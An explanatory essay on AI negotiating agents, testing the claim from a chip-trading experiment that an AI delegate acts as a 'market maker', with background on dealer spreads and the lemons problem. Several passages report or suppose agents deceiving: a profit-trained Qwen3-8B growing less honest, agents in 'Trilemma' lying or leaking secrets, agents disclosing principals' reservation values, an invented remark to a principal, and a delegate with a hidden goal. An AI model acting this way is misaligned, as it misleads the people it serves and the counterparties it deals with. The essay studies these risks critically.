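# AI agents as market makers: trusting offers said to benefit both sides

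## Principals, agents, counterparties and what each can see

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task for someone over many steps without fresh instructions at each one. Some agents now bargain. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, list existing products: Pine AI, where Li works, negotiates bills and cancels subscriptions by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses about prices and availability. Finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and drawing up a contract all take effort, and Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to reduce that effort. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines each person's agent as a "fiduciary extension of yourself" (a fiduciary is someone bound to put another's interests first). In Krier's account, these agents could strike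 deals that benefit both sides and that nobody today would take the trouble to look for. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, describe an AI bargainer in their trading experiment as a "market maker" whose offers also helped the other players.

A person who relies on such an agent can usually check only half of the claim that a deal benefits both sides. She knows what the deal is worth to her, but not what it is worth to the other person, because that depends on the other person's private values.

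### Three roles and two conversations

The principal is the person or firm the agent acts for, and the counterparty is the person or firm on the other side of the deal. In Li and Shi's account, the agent holds a separate conversation with each. The principal briefs the agent with facts, limits and instructions, asks about progress and receives the results. The counterparty never sees the briefing but may probe, flatter or invent a deadline to learn what it contains.

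The counterparty may have an agent as well. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, covers negotiations in which Claude acts for one person and another AI agent acts for the other. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side "without representing their interests".

Principals also differ in how much they supervise. A delegate is an agent that acts without its principal approving each step. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, people who used the delegate could read its rationale for a move but could not veto or change the move. The other players saw the quantities on offer and a written rationale, but their screens did not show whether a person or an AI had composed the proposal.

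The agent therefore knows more about the bargain as a whole than anyone else, since it has the briefing and both conversations. It still cannot see the counterparty's values and has to infer them from behaviour. In the experiment in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), purpose-built statistical agents did this by ruling out, after each acceptance or refusal, every set of values that the reply contradicted.

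### Gains, and what to measure them against

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) explains reservation values and surplus using a kilogram of rice. The buyer can get the rice on the open market for $2.00, so she will pay this seller no more than that. The seller can sell it there for $1.00, so he will take no less. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would still accept. Any price in between suits both. A party's surplus is what it gains from the deal, by its own values, compared with having no deal. At $1.50, each side's surplus is 50 cents.

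A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off, but it need not be fair. A trade at any price from $1.00 to $2.00 qualifies, including $1.95, at which the seller gains 95 cents and the buyer gains five.

The claim that an offer benefits both sides also means little without a stated baseline to measure the gains against. Qian and colleagues had people and AI models trade coloured chips, and assigned each player private values for most colours. In one game, a player who valued blue chips at $0.30 and red at $0.10 gave nine reds for nine blues and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blues for ten reds, a trade worth $2.00 to her, but she had only one red chip left. Her trade left her better off than no deal but 20 cents worse off than if she had waited one turn.

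### Ana, Ben and one offer

In an invented example modelled on that chip game, Ana and Ben each hold ten red chips and ten green ones. Ana values a red chip at $0.50 and a green chip at $0.80. Her agent offers Ben six of her red chips for five of his green. Ana would give up 6 × $0.50 = $3.00 and receive 5 × $0.80 = $4.00, a gain of $1.00. Her agent can't tell whether Ben would gain too, because only Ben knows how much he values each chip.

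| | Ben's value for a red chip | Ben's value for a green chip | Ben's gain | Ana's gain | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben prefers red | 0.90 | 0.40 | 5.40 − 2.00 = +3.40 | +1.00 | +4.40 |
| Ben prefers green | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.80 − 2.50 = −0.70 | +1.00 | +0.30 |

The agent proposes a trade to Ana and explains that Ben is short of red chips, so the trade suits them both. Ana gains 1.00 and sees the same offer and explanation whether Ben would gain 3.40 or lose 0.70, so she can't tell which is the case. Ben knows his own values and can refuse, but that protects him only as far as he correctly works out what the chips are worth to him.

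In the last column, the combined gain is positive even when Ben loses, because Ana gains more than he loses. A deal can therefore create value overall without being a Pareto improvement, so a claim that it creates value doesn't establish that it benefits both sides. Ana needs at least four greens for her six reds to come out ahead. If Ben prefers green, he will give up three at most, so no number of greens would suit them both. Ana could make the original offer benefit both of them by adding a cash payment of 0.80, which would leave her 0.20 better off and Ben 0.10 better off.

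Expected gains differ from received ones too. Economists call expected gains *ex ante* (before the facts are known) and received gains *ex post* (after). Suppose the agent estimates, from what it has seen of Ben, that there is a one in five chance he prefers red. His expected gain is then 0.2 × 3.40 − 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.12. The agent can report, with correct arithmetic, that it expects the trade to benefit Ben, even though it thinks he is four times as likely to lose as to gain. Expected gains also depend on the information used to estimate them. The agent expects Ben to gain 0.12, but Ben may already know that he would lose 0.70. Ana's gain of 1.00 is also only expected until Ben hands over the green chips.

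### Three questions about trust

"Can Ana trust her agent?" runs together at least three questions.

- Does the offer serve Ana?
- Does the offer serve Ben?
- Is what the agent reports to Ana about Ben true?

Almost any combination of answers is possible. An agent might truthfully report that Ben will probably lose, and leave the decision to Ana. Or it might invent a remark by Ben about collecting red chips when Ben does value red at 0.90, so that the offer benefits both of them even though the report is false.

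Ana can work out whether the offer serves her because the example gives the agent her exact values. Real principals rarely write down their values in full. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare this gap to an incomplete contract, because the designer of an AI system cannot specify everything she wants from it. They write that although these agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

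Even if the agent has Ana's values right, a gain of 1.00 may be a poor result, because an agent can fail its principal by being too generous as well as too greedy. If Ben prefers red, he would give all ten of his green chips for Ana's six reds and still gain 1.40, while Ana would gain 5.00. The agent's actual offer was a Pareto improvement, but it gained Ana 4.00 less than this, partly to Ben's benefit, and she would never find out.

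The evidence suggests that this is a common way for AI agents to fail. In Qian and colleagues' chip game, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both models from 2024, tended to propose trades that earned them little or even lost money, sometimes offering as many as five chips for each one requested. Newer models still fail this way. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, bargain against copies of themselves over cheap groceries, and in some rounds told one side the other's reservation value. With all five models, the informed side took less than half of the surplus, although theory predicts that it will take most of it. A seller running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 48% of the surplus when both sides had full information but 29% when only the seller did, because informed agents opened with softer offers and conceded more.

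Agents also reveal the principal's limits. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), formerly titled *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, tested 17 models with downloadable weights on a set of 1,764 simulated consumer negotiations. A fixed rule governs how the counterparty reacts, so the loss from a leak can be measured. The models disclosed the principal's reservation value in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model. For a simple rule-based agent, a single sentence disclosing that value cut the negotiated surplus from 0.70 to zero. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental.

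Li and Shi trace such lapses to training that rewards a model for pleasing whoever it is talking to, which in a negotiation is the counterparty rather than the principal. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Thomas Schelling's point that people often do well to bargain through someone less eager to settle than they are. A model trained to be agreeable may be more eager to settle than its principal. When Li and Shi instructed or trained models to guard the principal's secrets, they could not reduce leaks without making the models refuse more of the principal's legitimate requests, such as summarising her own notes.

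### Why Ana might care about Ben

The agent acts for Ana, but she may still have reasons to ask whether the offer serves Ben and whether the report about him is true.

Conscience is the most direct reason for Ana to care how Ben fares. Many people would not knowingly gain 1.00 from a trade in which a stranger loses 0.70, or would at least want to know about the loss. Krier cites research in which users expected a negotiating agent to respect their personal ethical limits and the reputation they wanted to have. Under a policy like Anthropic's, Ana's agent should be honest with Ben but not advocate for him. Only Ben is then responsible for looking after his interests, so if Ana cares about his outcome, she has to tell her agent.

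Ana may also have to answer for what the agent wrote. The law commonly holds principals to what their human agents say within their authority, and Ana could be held responsible for a false statement that induced Ben to sign. The law is less settled for AI agents. Zhu and colleagues describe an "accountability vacuum" in which it remains unclear whether the user, the algorithm or the developer is to blame for a loss. Ana has reason to be careful because she might have to bear that loss.

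If Ana and Ben are neighbours, or a shop and its supplier, the 1.00 she makes today may be small compared with what they could gain from trading for years. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the even, one-for-one swaps people favour in the chip game, which look wasteful if one counts only chips, work as signals of trustworthiness between people who expect to meet again. Their players met for a single session, so the experiment could not show how much a principal later loses when its agent skips those signals. Most real bargains also leave some time between agreement and delivery. If Ben works out in that time that he is losing 0.70, he may back out, dispute the terms or delay. Ana's gain then shrinks or vanishes, and she may have turned down other partners in the meantime.

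A false report about Ben should also worry Ana because the agent has misinformed her. How far she should generalise from it is debatable. Human negotiators bluff opponents but are honest with their clients, and an AI agent might separate the roles in the same way, though there is reason to doubt that it will. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, it got better deals and became less honest, though nobody had trained it to deceive. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acting for different users were told to cooperate and had no explicit payoff to pursue, yet conflicting demands often pushed them to deceive or to disclose private information. Pressure to finish a task affects what an agent tells its principal as much as what it tells the other side. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al.) sets the standard that Claude should basically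 never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, though it may decline to reveal things. An agent that met this standard could keep Ana's reservation value from Ben without misleading either of them.

Even if Ana cares only about herself, she needs the truth about Ben's preferences to judge her own deal. Suppose the agent reports that five green chips was the most Ben would give. If Ben prefers red, he would have given ten. If he prefers green, his limit was three, and he should have refused to give five. The report is false in both cases, but Ana cannot tell, because she can see only that she is 1.00 better off.

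## The experiment in which an AI delegate improved the offers on the table

Ana can't check whether a trade serves Ben, but a researcher who assigns both players' values can. Qian and colleagues designed a chip game that allows this check, and Zhu and colleagues added AI assistance to it in a paper first released in February 2026 and later revised. When players could hand their moves to an AI delegate, their groups gained more in total. In the first version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues also reported gains for players who never used the delegate to make an offer, which is why they compare the delegate to a market maker, a dealer who stands ready to buy and sell. The evidence that groups gained is moderate, but the evidence that the delegate helped players other than its user is weak.

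### How the game works

Three players each start with ten red, ten blue, ten purple and ten green chips. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For each of the other colours, the software draws a separate value for each player, from $0.10 to $1.00, and shows it only to that player.

Each of the three players makes three offers, for a total of nine in a game. In each offer, the proposer specifies how many chips of one colour to give and how many of another to receive. The other two players see the offer at the same time and privately accept or decline it. If both accept, the software picks one of them at random, so the proposer can't choose a partner. Everyone can see how many chips each player holds and the outcomes of earlier offers, but the players can't talk freely. In Qian and colleagues' study, the screen also showed what a player's chips would be worth after each proposed trade, which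 made a loss easy to spot. Players in that study earned a bonus equal to the increase in the value of their chips in one of their games, or no bonus if the value fell.

Qian and colleagues scored each group against the highest total value it could have reached if everyone had known everyone's values. In the formula, v(i, g) is the value that player i puts on a chip of colour g, and a(i, g) is the number of those chips that the player ends up with. The best allocation makes the sum of v(i, g) × a(i, g), over all players and colours, as large as possible while using exactly the chips in the game and leaving no player worse off than at the start. A group's score is its actual gain divided by the gain in that best allocation.

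Ana and Ben's trade shows how the score works. If Ben prefers red, the best allocation gives him all the red chips and Ana all the green ones. Ana gains 3.00 and Ben 5.00, for a total of 8.00. The agent's offer of six reds for five greens produced a combined gain of 4.40, so it scores 4.40 ÷ 8.00 = 0.55. Only the ideal allocation has to leave nobody worse off, so in a real game a trade that harms someone can still raise the group's score. The same offer would do this if Ben preferred green.

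In Qian and colleagues' study, the 24 groups of people who played with four colours scored 0.54 on average. The researchers' purpose-built statistical agents scored 0.73 from the same starting positions, so the people missed a good deal of the available value.

### One model, three kinds of help

Zhu and colleagues recruited 243 people and put them into 81 groups of three. Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each. On every turn, players decided privately whether to use the help or act alone.

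In the Advisor game, the AI recommended a move, which the player could send, change or ignore. In the Coach game, the player drafted a move first and the AI commented on it. In the Delegate game, a player who called on the AI handed over the turn, and the AI chose and made the move. All three games used the same model with nearly the same strategic instructions, so differences between them should come from how people could use the AI, not from how capable it was.

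For games without any AI, Zhu and colleagues relied on the people in Qian and colleagues' earlier study. The random order of games makes the Advisor, Coach and Delegate games comparable with one another, but not with this baseline, which came from different people who played two games instead of three. Practice might account for part of any gain over the baseline. Groups averaged 0.556 in their first game and 0.611 in their third, though that difference was not statistically significant. However, the Advisor games came out almost level with the baseline. If the new players had been more practised or more able, they should have done better in those games too, unless the Advisor made their results worse.

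### How much the groups gained

| Games | Share of best possible total | Difference from baseline | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 0.537 | | | |
| Advisor | 0.543 | +0.006 | 0.888 | 1.00 |
| Coach | 0.563 | +0.026 | 0.506 | 1.00 |
| Delegate | 0.621 | +0.084 | 0.033 | 0.10 |

For Ana and Ben, with a best possible gain of $8.00, an improvement of 0.084 would be worth 67 cents.

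A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI help had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Testing three kinds of help makes it more likely that at least one will show a large difference by chance, so Zhu and colleagues applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three. This raises the Delegate p-value from 0.033 to 0.10. They still call the group gain significant in the revision's abstract, which is true only without the correction. The delegate may well have helped, but the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the gain.

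Randomisation best protects the comparison between the Delegate and Advisor games, because the same people played both. The difference between the two gains is 0.078, nearly the whole effect, so the choice of baseline probably didn't produce the result.

The average results for individual players add little because they are the group figures divided by three. The average player took 0.179 of the group's best possible total in the baseline games and 0.028 more in Delegate games. The p-value for this difference is 0.067 before correction and 0.20 after it. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a later paper, cites the experiment as showing that participants' "outcomes were better under the delegate model", which is a firmer claim than the individual figures support.

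### Users diluted good advice

The Delegate seemed to work best, but only 19% of players chose it when Zhu and colleagues asked which form of help they would use again. More chose the Advisor (44%), while 15% chose the Coach and 21% wanted no AI at all. One player who liked the Advisor explained, "I also like that I still have full control."

Players used that control, sending the Advisor's recommended offer unchanged only 70.6% of the time. In Coach games, they kept their original offer 69.5% of the time after reading the AI's comments, and their original decision to accept or decline 96% of the time, even when the AI had recommended something else.

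In the revision, Zhu and colleagues' main explanation is that the Delegate did better because nobody could edit its offers. They found that offers written by the AI created more joint surplus (the proposer's gain plus the receiver's) than offers written by people in all three kinds of game. In the Advisor and Coach games, however, users changed or ignored many of the AI's suggestions, and trading drifted back towards what people do on their own.

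The explanation is plausible, but players chose when to ask for help, so the AI may have written its offers at moments when there was more to gain. Players used it for offers at a fairly steady rate throughout the game, rather than mainly in the first round, when the best trades were still open. Their timing could still have favored the AI in other ways. In Coach games, players had 60 seconds for a proposal, and drafting an offer, waiting about ten seconds for comments, reading them and redrafting took 35 to 40 seconds. Some players who ignored the Coach may have run short of time.

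The players who edited the offers were not necessarily foolish. Zhu and colleagues deliberately did not tell players that the AI traded better than people do, and a careful principal has good reason to shrink a strange-looking offer from an agent of unknown quality. But when Ana reviews her agent's offers, she will apply the same caution to a good offer that looks strange as to a bad one. Unless she can tell them apart, she will avoid some losses and miss some gains, without knowing which are larger.

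### Did the delegate help people who did not use it?

Zhu and colleagues counted a player as a user if the AI made at least one offer on that player's behalf, and as a non-user otherwise. Non-users, who made all their own offers, seemed to benefit most. In Delegate games they scored 0.218 on average, compared with 0.201 for users and 0.179 for players in the baseline games.

In the first version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues explain this as a spillover, a benefit to people who did not use the AI. They write that delegation "acts as a *market maker*, improving the trading environment for all participants". They attribute 48.8% of the total gain to non-users, and their calculation implies that non-users were about a third of the players.

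The mechanism Zhu and colleagues propose starts with the delegates' offers, which were larger and less even trades than those people proposed. Among accepted offers, the distribution of receivers' gains was shifted upward when a delegate rather than a person had made the offer (p = 0.002). There was no such shift in Advisor or Coach games. Players who proposed through the delegate gained slightly less per trade on average, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a concession to get the offer accepted. Ana's agent would similarly give up a little of her gain so that Ben gained enough to agree.

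This is close to what a person would hope for from an agent that benefits both sides. But the comparison of receivers' gains covers only accepted offers, and it doesn't measure what non-users would have earned in a game without delegates. The evidence for that is the gap between 0.218 and 0.179, which has a p-value of 0.054 before correction and 0.16 after. Zhu and colleagues also give a p-value of 0.033 for the same gap elsewhere in the first version, but that isn't significant after correction either.

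A larger problem, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in the revision, is that players decided for themselves whether to use the delegate. Players who found the game harder tended to earn less and to rely more on AI, and those who wanted no AI reported the least mental effort. Non-users in Delegate games may therefore include many strong traders who would have exceeded 0.179 anyway.

The Advisor games can be used to test the market-maker account, because players sent many AI offers there too. They asked the Advisor for help with 55% of their offers and sent its recommendation unchanged about 71% of the time, so roughly 39% of all offers in those games came straight from the AI, compared with 48.5% in Delegate games. If such offers help whoever receives them, non-users in Advisor games should have received about four-fifths of the spillover seen in Delegate games, which would put them about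 0.03 above the baseline. They scored 0.162, which is 0.017 below the baseline. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance could account for some of the discrepancy, but the market-maker account predicts a spillover in Advisor games and the results don't show one.

AI offers created more joint surplus than human ones in Advisor games too. This weakens a possible defence of the market-maker account, that users edited out the large, uneven offers that mattered. The first version contains an argument of this kind. The account would now hold only if the extra surplus in Advisor games went mainly to the proposers, perhaps because users who adjusted offers did so in their own favour. That could be true, but it would also mean that the benefit to others depended on the delegate making concessions its user would have removed.

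Self-selection explains the pattern more simply. Using the delegate means giving up the move, so confident players may decline it. Asking the Advisor takes almost no effort, so the people who ignore it may be those paying the least attention to the game. Non-users would look strong in Delegate games and weak in Advisor games even if the AI's offers had no effect on them. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

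Two further details weaken the case for the spillover. First, if offers from other people's delegates help a player, more of them should help more, but Zhu and colleagues found almost no relationship between a player's surplus and the number of AI offers the other two players had made (a slope of 0.004, p = 0.443). They suggest that the presence of good AI offers matters, rather than their number, which is possible, but the market-maker account does not predict it. Second, non-users are defined only by their offers, so some may have let the delegate accept or decline offers for them. Players handed over about 26% of those decisions in Delegate games. Part of the spillover could therefore be the delegate's direct help to the player it acted for.

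The revision also contains an estimate that is incompatible with the spillovers in the market-maker account. Zhu and colleagues report that, after adjusting for players who had access to the delegate but didn't use it, the gain from delegating was roughly 1.5 times the average gain from having access. The usual method is to divide the average gain by the share of people who used the help, which here was about 65%, and 1 ÷ 0.65 is about 1.5. That method assumes that access changes nothing for non-users, so the users must have produced the whole gain. If non-users gained from other people's delegates, the method counts money that went to non-users as users' gains.

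### What the delegate's instructions contained

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues print the instructions they wrote for the AI. Its "sole directive" was to secure the maximum possible surplus by the end of the game. As a delegate, it acted for one named player and received that player's exact values, everyone's chip counts and the history of past offers. They told it to propose only trades that would make money for its player and that someone was likely to accept.

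The instructions contain no request to benefit the other players and no ban on offers that would leave them worse off. When receivers gained from the delegate's offers, it was because the delegate needed someone to accept. That need does much to protect receivers in this game, since players know exactly what each chip is worth to them and can tell when an offer would leave them worse off.

The large, uneven offers were partly due to the instructions. Zhu and colleagues told the AI to avoid very conservative trades, such as one chip for one chip, because it would have only three chances to propose. In the revision they identify the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Qian and colleagues gave that model simpler instructions, it favoured one-for-one trades, which made up roughly 90% of offers from the two small models they tested. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI models make markets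 without such guidance, which here came from researchers who understood the game.

The delegate gave its player a short explanation of each move, and the instructions include sample explanations. In one, the delegate reports that Player C "has consistently sought purple chips" and will probably accept. In another, it reports that two players avoid purple and seem eager for red, and that the trade "tests whether they undervalue blue". Both samples give the other players' apparent preferences as a reason to expect them to accept, but neither includes a claim that those players will be better off.

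Ana could check the game's public log to see whether Player C had kept asking for purple, but not how much C valued it. She could also catch plain mistakes, such as the one in a sample where the trade asks for red chips but the explanation calls them blue. She could not check an estimate of what C stood to gain. According to the revised appendix, the AI was meant to weigh "estimated counterpart gains" when it answered an offer, so it may have produced such estimates regularly. The researchers had assigned C's values and could have checked each estimate for accuracy, but their main analyses instead cover surplus, how often people used the AI and which kind of help they preferred.

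For this reason the experiment bears on only some of the questions Ana would ask. It offers some evidence that an agent working for one person can make offers that also benefit the receivers, since an outsider with access to everyone's values confirmed those gains. Whether players could have recognised such offers themselves remains untested, because each saw only their own gains and the delegate's reasons. To make delegates safer, Zhu and colleagues suggest letting users set a minimum gain, a maximum trade size and a short window in which to veto a move. These measures protect the user but still leave the other side's gain hidden.

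The setting was also easier for the agent than most real bargains would be. The agent knew its principal's values exactly, and it had no open conversation in which to flatter, pressure or mislead the other players. The researchers wrote one goal for all the delegates. No delegate had a second, secret goal, such as steering good trades towards one of the other players, so the results can't show whether the people who trusted their delegate would have noticed one.

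## What a market maker does, and how an AI negotiator differs

Zhu and colleagues took the term "market maker" from finance. An airport currency booth is a familiar example of one. It buys euros at a lower posted price and sells them at a higher one, and any traveller can take either price. The booth keeps a stock of euros so that it can serve a buyer before a seller arrives. It earns the difference between the two prices, which traders call the spread.

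Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses the same elements in its definition: a market maker continuously offers to buy and sell, trades with its own capital and sets its own prices. One version adds that it sets those prices generally "rather than in respect of each particular transaction". A currency exchange booth charges every traveller the same price, whatever they want the euros for, whereas an AI negotiator usually tailors each offer to its recipient.

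### Dealers, brokers, platforms and mediators

A market maker, or dealer, trades for itself, while a broker arranges trades for a client. US securities law, which the Federal Reserve's *Definitions and Application* reproduces, defines a broker as someone in the business of "effecting transactions in securities for the account of others". Estate agents do similar work for houses. Shahidi and colleagues note that human agents often charge a percentage of the price, and a client can work out how this affects the agent's advice. On a 2% commission, holding out for another $10,000 earns the agent only $200, so the agent may prefer a quick sale.

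A platform gives traders a place to meet. Under the same US law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions and application*, an exchange provides "a market place or facilities for bringing together purchasers and sellers" of securities. It can do this without proposing any trades.

A mediator helps two sides reach an agreement but usually can't impose one. Dickinson's *Mediation, Walrasian Tâtonnement, and Negotiations as an Exchange Economy* models a mediator in a dispute over two issues, such as profits and job security. The mediator suggests a rate at which the sides could trade one issue for the other, sees what each side then asks for, and adjusts the rate until the demands are compatible. The mediator needs to know very little about what either side privately values, but both sides have to trust the mediator enough to state their demands.

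Dickinson also considers a mediator with a stake in the outcome, such as a government mediating between two others. If neither the current positions nor the available trades lead to the settlement the mediator wants, it can add its own money or arms until that settlement leaves both sides better off than before.

| | Acts for | Whose goods and money | Who decides the terms | Usual income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
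| Market maker | Itself | Its own | It names prices, and customers take them or leave | The spread |
| Broker | A client | The client's | The client, with the broker's advice | A commission |
| Platform | No particular trader | The traders' | The traders, within its rules | Fees |
| Mediator | Neither side, if neutral | The two sides' | The two sides | A fee or salary |
| AI delegate in the chip game | One player | That player's | The delegate, if someone accepts | None |

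### Why a dealer asks 102 and bids 98

A dealer would need a spread even if it had no rent or wages to pay. Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed this in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, using a model of a dealer with no costs and, because of competition, no profit. The dealer faces adverse selection, meaning that people who know more than it does will trade with it only when the deal is bad for the dealer.

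For example, a dealer might trade a share that is equally likely to turn out to be worth 110 or 90, so it is worth 100 on average. A fifth of the dealer's customers know which it will be. They buy if it is 110 and sell if it is 90. The rest trade for other reasons, such as needing cash, and are as likely to buy as to sell. The dealer can't tell the two groups apart. If it bought and sold at 100, it would break even on average with the uninformed customers and lose 10 to each informed one.

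To find a break-even price, the dealer has to work out what the share is worth *given that somebody wants to buy it*.

1. If the share is worth 110, all the informed customers buy, and so do half of the others. That makes 20% + 40% = 60% of customers.
2. If the share is worth 90, no informed customer buys, so only the 40% remain.
3. The two values were equally likely beforehand. A purchase therefore raises the chance of 110 from 50% to 60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 60%.
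4. Given a purchase, the share is worth 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90 = 102 on average.

The dealer must ask 102, because it would lose money on average at a lower price and a rival would undercut it at a higher one. The same steps for a customer who wants to sell give a bid of 98. More generally, if a share *m* of the customers are informed, the ask is 100 + 10*m* and the bid is 100 − 10*m*.

Out of every hundred customers, the 20 informed ones gain 8 each, since they pay 102 for something worth 110 or receive 98 for something worth 90. The dealer loses 160 to them and recovers it from the other 80, who lose 2 each on average. Bagehot described the business this way in 1971. In a passage that *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes, he wrote that a wider spread reduces what a market maker loses to customers who trade on information and increases what it earns from those who trade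 because they need to.

Real spreads also reflect clearing costs, the cost of holding stock and the dealer's market power. Glosten and Harris (1988), in *Estimating the Components of the Bid/Ask Spread*, used trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1981 to 1983 to separate these from the part due to unequal information.

Each trade also changes the next quote. After one purchase the dealer thinks the share is worth 102, and the same reasoning starting from 102 gives a new ask of 103.85 and a new bid of 100. A sale would bring its estimate back to 100. If the share really is worth 110, about 30 of the next 50 customers will buy and 20 will sell. The ten extra purchases would take the dealer's estimate from 100 to about 109.7. Glosten and Milgrom prove that the dealer's estimate and the informed traders' estimates converge as long as customers keep both buying and selling. The informed customers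 make money, but their trades reveal what they know to everyone who can see the price.

The process can also fail because real uninformed customers, unlike those in the example, have limits on the prices they will accept. Suppose half of all customers were informed, so that the ask had to be 105, but the uninformed would pay no more than 103. The uninformed would leave, and the only remaining buyers would know the share was worth 110. The dealer would lose on every sale below 110, so it would stop selling. Glosten and Milgrom point out that a closed market tends to stay closed, because the trades that would have revealed the information no longer happen.

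### When the proposer knows more

The dealer in this model knows less than some of its customers and sets its prices to protect itself. With an AI negotiator, the side making the offer may be the one that knows more. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to draw on experience from millions of transactions in markets such as housing, where most people trade once in a decade. Such an agent could know far more about a flat, its neighbourhood and the going rent than the person reading its proposal.

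This changes how much a person loses by accepting an offer. Suppose a proposer knows what the share is worth and makes only the profitable offer. It offers to sell at 102 only when the share is worth 90, and to buy at 98 only when the share is worth 110, so anyone who accepts loses 12 every time. The dealer's uninformed customers traded at the same prices but lost only 2 on average.

The dealer's customers do better because they choose which side of the trade to take. If the share is worth 90, a customer who buys at 102 loses 12, but one who sells at 98 gains 8. A customer who picks a side by tossing a coin therefore loses 2 on average, which is half the spread. The same is true if the share is worth 110, and even if the dealer secretly knows the value. A narrow spread therefore limits what a dealer can take from people who trade for their own reasons, as long as the dealer quotes both prices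 and lets customers choose. This limit doesn't apply to a proposer who makes a single offer, because the proposer has already chosen the side.

Adverse selection arises only when one side knows something that affects what the deal is worth to the other side. This is common with used cars, houses, jobs and company shares, but it can't happen in the chip game, because a green chip is worth 0.80 to Ana whatever Ben or her agent knows. The experiment therefore tested an AI "market maker" in a setting without the problem that leads real market makers to charge a spread.

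### A trade that could benefit both, which the buyer should refuse

This problem can stop trade even when every item is worth more to the buyer than to its owner. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) makes this argument with used cars, where the owner knows whether the car is bad (a "lemon") and the buyer doesn't. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) gives a simple version with two qualities of car. Suppose, for illustration, that half the cars are sound and worth $12,000 to a buyer, and half are faulty and worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $8,000, so an owner who values a sound car at $9,000 keeps it. Only faulty cars are left, and buyers who realise this will pay no more than $4,000.

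With many grades of quality, the market can disappear altogether. Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, turned Akerlof's argument into a bargaining problem. A seller owns something whose value to him, *v*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only he knows *v*, but the buyer knows that the item is worth 1.5*v* to her. Whatever *v* is, any price between *v* and 1.5*v* would benefit both of them. If *v* is 80, for instance, a price of 100 would leave each of them 20 better off.

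If she offers 60, the seller accepts only when *v* is 60 or less. The items she can get for 60 are therefore worth 30 to their sellers on average, and 45 to her. She would lose 15 on average, so she should not make the offer, or accept it if someone else proposes it.

Changing the price doesn't help. At any price *p* up to 100, the items on offer are worth *p*/2 to their sellers on average and 0.75*p* to her, so on average she loses a quarter of what she pays. An offer of 100 would have been a good price for the item worth 80, but every seller accepts it and she loses 25 on average. Her best bid is therefore zero, and buyer and seller miss a joint gain that would have averaged 25, even though no one lied.

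An agent could easily propose 60 in good faith. The item is worth 50 to the seller on average and 75 to the buyer, so at 60 the seller appears to gain 10 and the buyer 15. Both averages are correct, but they include items that the seller would refuse to sell at that price. Among the sales that would go through, the buyer gains only if *v* is above 40, which happens one time in three.

People make the same mistake. Charness and Levin (2007), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, report that bids in this problem usually fall between 50 and 75. When earlier researchers asked participants to write down their reasoning, a typical answer ended "so if I offer (say) 65 we both make handsome profits". Charness and Levin removed the seller to test whether participants were misjudging him, and participants still bid too much. In this version, they chose a bid and then turned over one of a hundred cards.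 If the bid was high enough, they received one and a half times the number on the card, minus their bid. When Charness and Levin instead described the equivalent gambles directly, so that nobody had to work out what a successful bid implied, about 80% chose correctly.

An agent can mislead its principal with a summary that contains nothing false, even without meaning to. It could accurately describe the same offer to buy at 60 as "worth 75 to you on average" or "worth 45 to you if the seller says yes", and a principal who reads only the first description will probably approve the offer.

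According to lecture notes from MIT, unequal information prevents many trades that would have benefited both sides, and the trades that do happen may favour whoever knows more. A knowledgeable intermediary could make some of the missed trades possible. Akerlof describes merchants who can judge a car's quality and guarantee it, and who earn up to the full difference between the car's value to its owner and its value to the buyer. A merchant who knew that *v* was 80 could buy at 90 and sell at 110, and the owner, merchant and buyer would each gain at least 10. An AI agent with the same knowledge might do as well, but only if the buyer had some reason to believe it. A merchant's guarantee gives the buyer a reason, because the merchant pays if the car turns out badly.

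### How far the delegate resembles a market maker

The delegate in the chip game resembles a dealer in that it makes offers that either of the other players can accept or decline. This similarity is the main reason Zhu and colleagues chose the term.

An AI negotiator may also resemble a dealer in that its trades give other people information. A delegate's bold trade might have shown other players what was possible. In their revision, Zhu and colleagues report that the trades people proposed for themselves produced an average joint surplus of 3.11 in Delegate games, compared with 2.68 in Advisor games and 2.75 in Coach games. We would expect this difference if players learned from the delegates, but self-selection could also explain it, along with the high scores of players who never used the delegate.

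The delegate lacks the other features of a market maker. Under Qian and colleagues' rules, each proposal is a single swap that expires at the end of the turn, so the delegate can't keep an offer open or invite the others to trade in either direction. The chips it trades belong to its user, who receives all the gains.

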